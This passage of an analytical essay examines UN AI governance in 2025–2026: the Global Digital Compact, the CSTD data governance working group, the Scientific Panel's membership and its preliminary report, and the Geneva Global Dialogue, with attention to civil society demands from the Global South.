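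After the Compact's adoption, they nevertheless advised civil society to take part. In their October essay, they call the Compact imperfect but "here", and recommend monitoring the Panel and the Dialogue and bringing human rights and data justice into their work. They also suggest a campaign for a resolution on digital rights at the UN Human Rights Council. On 31 October, Gurumurthy joined officials from Canada's foreign ministry and the UN human rights office on a panel about how to carry out the Compact, according to IT for Change's *What's next for the Global Digital Compact*. The drawback of taking part is that organisers can cite critics' presence as proof that a process is inclusive, but a boycott would have left more of the discussion to companies.

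### The working group on data

Gurumurthy soon had a chance to test her own advice as a member of the working group on data governance, which the CSTD formed in March 2025. The group has 27 states and 27 non-state members. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists eight members each from business and civil society, seven from academia and four from technical organisations. The business members include people from Microsoft, the Chinese company Alibaba and the International Chamber of Commerce.

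Companies do not hold a majority of the seats, and 17 of the 27 states are developing countries. The academic seats are less balanced. Six of the seven academics work at institutions in North America or Europe and the seventh works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so none works at one in Africa or Latin America.

The main dispute is over "interoperability". Gurumurthy supports technical interoperability, in which computer systems use common formats and can exchange data. But the Compact also calls for interoperable data governance, meaning that countries' laws should be compatible enough for data to cross borders easily. She and Chami objected that this could push countries towards a single set of rules, probably written by those with the strongest data industries. A hospital in Ghana and one in Germany could record blood pressure in the same format even if their governments set different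 conditions for selling the records.

In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, her January 2026 submission to the group, Gurumurthy (2026) described how the members had divided. Canada argued for strong privacy protection but warned against unduly restricting data flows, and it seeks binding trade commitments against such restrictions. The International Chamber of Commerce thought countries could keep control of their data and still let it move freely by recognising one another's privacy laws. Indonesia and Tanzania wanted time to build their own infrastructure first. Gurumurthy sided with Indonesia and Tanzania and proposed keeping data flows out of trade negotiations altogether. She would let countries attach conditions to the use of data, an approach she calls "bounded openness".

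Gurumurthy had some support from Iran, which argued, much as she does, that societies have rights over the data they produce collectively. But a government can use such a claim to take control of its citizens' data. Gurumurthy's proposals include a community's right to opt out of datasets, but she also assigns a right of "data self-determination" to both communities and nations. The submission does not settle which should prevail if they conflict.

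The members also have to make benefit-sharing workable. ODET reports that once developers have combined many datasets, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One South African speech dataset avoids this calculation by charging for access upfront. African researchers use it for free, while others pay a fee that goes towards collecting more local data. This arrangement is close to the conditional access that Gurumurthy and Ashraf proposed in 2024, but it requires no international agreement.

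The work has taken longer than planned. The CSTD's draft terms of reference (2025) provided for at most five meetings by April 2026. According to UNCTAD, a first draft of the progress report was still on the agenda for the sixth meeting, in June 2026. A seventh was scheduled for September, and UNCTAD scheduled an eighth for 4 and 5 November, also to prepare the report. Gurumurthy and Chami had expected recommendations in September 2026, when the General Assembly opened its 81st session. The mandate's deadline is looser, since it only requires a report by that session, which runs until September 2027.

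By then the Compact will be under review. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warned that governments might settle the scope of the 2027 review in a little-noticed procedural decision before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January. A narrow scope would make it harder for developing countries to reopen the finance and data questions that negotiators left unresolved in 2024.

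## The scientific panel and the global dialogue, 2025–2026

The Global Digital Compact left governments to negotiate the rules of the Panel and the Dialogue, and in early 2025 the UN ran a survey on what those rules should be. Five organisations from the Global Digital Justice Forum, including IT for Change, prepared a joint reply in February at a meeting in Johannesburg that IT for Change co-organised. They wanted the Panel to gather evidence on AI's social, economic and ecological effects and to recommend policies. According to the Forum's summary, they also wanted it to consider regional differences in resources and harm to particular groups, such as Indigenous people.

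They proposed a panel of at most 50 people, ten from each of the UN's five regional groups, with room for experts in "small AI" (systems that need relatively little data and computing power). People backed by industry could not be members, though the Panel could consult companies. Donors would have no influence over its agenda, and people from poorer regions would get financial help to take part. The Dialogue would meet within or alongside existing UN processes, which would save small organisations the cost of another conference.

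The five organisations feared that the new bodies would create an "illusion of inclusion". A minister from a poor country can speak at a UN meeting while a few companies and governments make the decisions elsewhere. The organisations also feared delay. Because the Panel reports every year, an official who dislikes a proposed AI law can always argue that legislators should wait for the next report. The organisations therefore asked for compliance mechanisms to turn guidelines into enforceable rules. This was their most ambitious demand, because neither body could enforce anything unless states first accepted binding obligations.

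### Resolution 79/325 and the 40 members

The General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), partly met some of the February demands. The regional figures below are based on the nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, with Türkiye counted under Western Europe and Others.

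| Point | February 2025 demand | Resolution and appointed Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Evidence on social, economic and ecological effects | "Opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI, from existing research |
| Policy advice | Recommendations | Reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Size | At most 50 members | 40 members, for three years |
| Regional balance | Ten from each UN region | No quotas: 15 from Western Europe and Others, 10 from Asia and the Pacific, 8 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 from Eastern Europe |
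| Company ties | No industry-backed members | Candidates disclose conflicts of interest; at most two members with the same affiliation |
| Funding | Protection from donors' influence | Voluntary contributions, including from companies, with public disclosure |

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a February summary of the first consultations, would have let the Panel "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps" rather than restricting it to existing research. The restriction particularly handicaps the Global South. As the Panel's members later wrote in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-language settings, and economic studies are skewed towards large firms and formal work. If nobody has studied how AI affects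 street traders in Lagos, the Panel has to wait for someone else to pay for the research.

Counting members by nationality also makes the Panel look more geographically balanced than it is. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. They may know their home countries well, but their membership does little to strengthen universities there. The Panel does include people who build AI for neglected languages, as the five organisations had wanted. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, which works on African languages, and Leslie Teo leads the development of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia.

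The demand to exclude industry failed. Five panel members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and others have founded smaller AI firms. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests but does not require the UN to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found that the panel's preliminary report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database.

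They also criticised the Panel's funding. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The UN named the donors but did not disclose the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Their criticism carries some weight because Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that recommended such a panel.

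In February 2026, the General Assembly held a recorded vote on the appointments at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, they passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's call for fair inclusion.

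### Policy advice and company scientists

There is a good case for keeping the Panel out of policymaking. Suppose it reports that three-quarters of the world's largest AI computing capacity is in one country. A government that wants to tax technology companies can use the figure, and so can one that wants to attract their investment. If the Panel also recommended a tax, the government seeking investment would have a reason to dispute the figure. Scientists also have no mandate from voters to decide how much privacy a country should give up for economic growth. The Panel's members argue that a scientific role should make their findings comparable across regions and help those findings outlast changes of government.

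The case for including companies is based on what they know. In 2025, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models, and government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended an industry advisory council to keep the UN's experts informed about new risks, with a second council for civil society. Its proposal would also have let up to three people with industry ties join each working group. The General Assembly was more permissive, since it set no overall limit on how many of the 40 members could be company employees.

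The February submission suggests how the Global Digital Justice Forum would answer. It proposed letting the Panel consult companies without appointing their staff, so a Google scientist could explain how the company tests a model without helping to decide what the report says about Google. Company scientists may also be unable to share confidential information even if they are members. The coalition's answer is persuasive on this point, but a member who reads every draft can catch technical mistakes that an outside witness would never see.

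On policy advice, the coalition started from the premise that AI is closely tied to existing power structures and economic models. It would probably reply that no description of AI's effects can be politically neutral. McNeil (2026) makes that argument directly in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, pointing out that somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk and which solutions deserve attention.

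The preliminary report partly supports him. It says that poor countries need to create the right conditions for private investment and that Guterres's proposed global fund might help. The Panel therefore made policy suggestions, though cautious ones, despite the rule against prescribing policy. The rule also let members mention some remedies without explaining why they preferred them to others. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish how it chooses priorities and to present disagreements openly, which would meet part of the coalition's concern without a new mandate.

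### The coalition's demands for Geneva

Before the first Dialogue, the UN again invited written submissions. In its submission of 7 May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to replace voluntary safety commitments with binding standards of public accountability. It proposed an independent mechanism that would require risk assessments of high-risk systems before release and audits afterwards. The coalition also endorsed the UN human rights office's call for moratoria on high-risk systems and a ban on uses incompatible with human rights law.

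It called for a "precautionary approach" as the baseline, under which governments could restrict a technology that might cause serious harm before they had proof that it did. The Panel later described a problem that makes this approach attractive. Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but AI changes so quickly that it may be too late to act once they have it.

But precaution can also delay useful systems. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and has saved thousands of patients from blindness. The coalition would require advance assessments only for high-risk systems, but these would probably include medical screening. An assessment can also help, however. The Indian program worked because an existing care network treated the patients it identified, and an assessor could have checked in advance that this network was in place.

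On public finance, the coalition again proposed a "CERN for AI", this time as a network of research centres with a central hub. It also wanted the Dialogue to take a Global South perspective in helping to carry out two of the Advisory Body's 2024 proposals, the capacity development network and the standards exchange.

The standards exchange is more than a technical matter because safety tests depend on where their designers expect harm to occur. According to the Panel, AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A model could pass every English-language test and still help write a mobile money scam in a local East African language. If African regulators helped choose the standards, they could ask for tests of such cases.

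The coalition asked that participants from outside government get at least half of the speaking time and that a civil society representative help draft the final summary. It also wanted the summary to record disagreements under each theme, so that minority views would not be left out for the sake of consensus.

In July, the coalition and the Global South Alliance issued the joint statement that CIPESA published. They called for a moratorium on the sale and use of remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, and for a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations. The Dialogue could not have addressed autonomous weapons because Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI.

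### Concentrated power in the Panel's first report

The Panel had only three months between its first meeting in March 2026 and its preliminary report, which the UN released on 1 July. Even so, the members gave considerable space to concentrated power and broadly agreed with the coalition's diagnosis. The UN says the Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. Several steps in the supply chain for advanced chips each depend on one supplier with at least 80 per cent of the world market: NVIDIA for design, TSMC for production and the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced printing machines. The members warned that this concentration lets companies charge high prices and may weaken democratic accountability.

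According to the joint statement, American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of global AI data centre capacity. In the Panel's figures, which measure location rather than control, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. An American company's data centre in Malaysia would count towards the rest of the world, so ownership could be even more concentrated than location.

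The Panel's view of developing countries was close to IT for Change's 2024 distinction between using AI and being able to make it. Its members wrote that the divide concerns the capacity to influence AI's development, and that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may end up "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". They suggested local infrastructure, joint doctoral programmes, national safety institutes and models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Once a country has a copy of such a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and sensitive data can stay within the country. But anyone can also remove the model's safeguards, which is a security risk.

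Citing UNCTAD, the Panel's members wrote that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. The number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count of states that had endorsed none of seven non-UN initiatives, which is a narrower claim. By July 2026 the figure also poorly described participation at the UN, since 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue.

McNeil credits the Panel with discussing economic power more directly than earlier UN texts, but thinks its remedies would increase the reach of the companies that hold that power. A country can build a data centre through a domestic firm and still depend on NVIDIA's chips, Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. A global fund could create the same dependence if technology companies contributed computing time and training instead of cash. His objection is strongest against contributions that tie the recipient to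 one supplier. A university given cash to spend on any equipment would have more choice, even if most available chips came from one company.

### What the Dialogue agreed on

More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States stayed away. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that another speaker, Linda Bonyo of the Nairobi-based Lawyers Hub, said too many discussions of AI governance take place in Geneva.

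The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
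- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place for cooperation.

The emphasis on capacity over access resembles the coalition's own argument. But the four points contain no binding standards, precautionary approach or public financing mechanism, and they omit the principle that rich countries owe more than poor ones. The wording on investment leaves open who should pay. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves and it has no legal force, so it does not commit any government to act.

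Five civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Justice Forum, had published their own account on 31 July. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they called the Dialogue "an important start" but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented. They also found that human rights had received uneven attention and that governments and other participants had few chances to address each other directly. They asked the organisers to help people from the Global South obtain visas and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks in advance.

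The five coalitions pointed out that the 2.2 billion people who are offline are also largely missing from the data used to develop AI. Developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones, so this gap in the data can persist even after people get connected. The coalitions therefore wanted states to treat data about these communities, collected with their consent, as basic infrastructure.

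The Global Digital Justice Forum seems to have lost some of its economic demands by joining a larger alliance. The read-out keeps the precautionary approach and binding accountability, and it repeats the July joint statement's sentence on communities' rights over shared data. But it mentions neither common but differentiated responsibilities nor a CERN for AI. The other coalitions may have confined the text to points that all five already supported, rather than opposed these ideas.

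### A financing problem or a political one

The South Centre was closer to the coalition on funding. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for the global fund, mandatory technology transfer and "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". In April, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) had already set out developing countries' priorities for the Panel, including benefit-sharing.

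The South Centre wanted to classify AI training data as a sovereign resource, with each developing country controlling how others use it. The Global Digital Justice Forum also defends national sovereignty, but it would give communities rights over their own data as well, which could stop a government from selling access to a minority's health records.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation in Goa, were less convinced that capacity should come first. They praised the consultations, noting that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they thought the Dialogue treated limited access to AI as a shortage to overcome, without addressing who profits from AI's spread or whether the technology works in development projects. IT for Change had made much the same criticism of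 the interim report in 2024.

They also found that speakers discussed harms without naming the companies or governments that caused them. Many of these harms were already well documented, so more discussion would add little. Because the UN cannot enforce the Dialogue's conclusions, they wanted it to give regulators and civil society practical tools, such as standards for government purchases and rules for reporting incidents. A health ministry could use a purchasing standard without waiting for a treaty, for example by refusing to buy software whose developer will not disclose its error rates for local patients. If the buyer is small, though, the developer may prefer to lose the sale.

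### From Geneva to New York

IT for Change scheduled its own session in Geneva for 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. ITU lists the session as *Putting data justice at the heart of AI governance* (2026). Data was also Gurumurthy's subject in the CSTD working group that year. She had also argued for local AI at an open forum, and Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* lists her among the speakers.

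The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations. Its task is harder than the first one's because the co-chairs have to hold negotiations between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum. During the review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms.

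On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent oversight would go beyond the powers of the Panel and the Dialogue, and resembles the mechanism the Global Digital Justice Forum requested in May. But the framework could control dangerous systems well without changing who holds computing power, data and profits. Guterres's successor will have to persuade governments to agree to the framework, including the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel.
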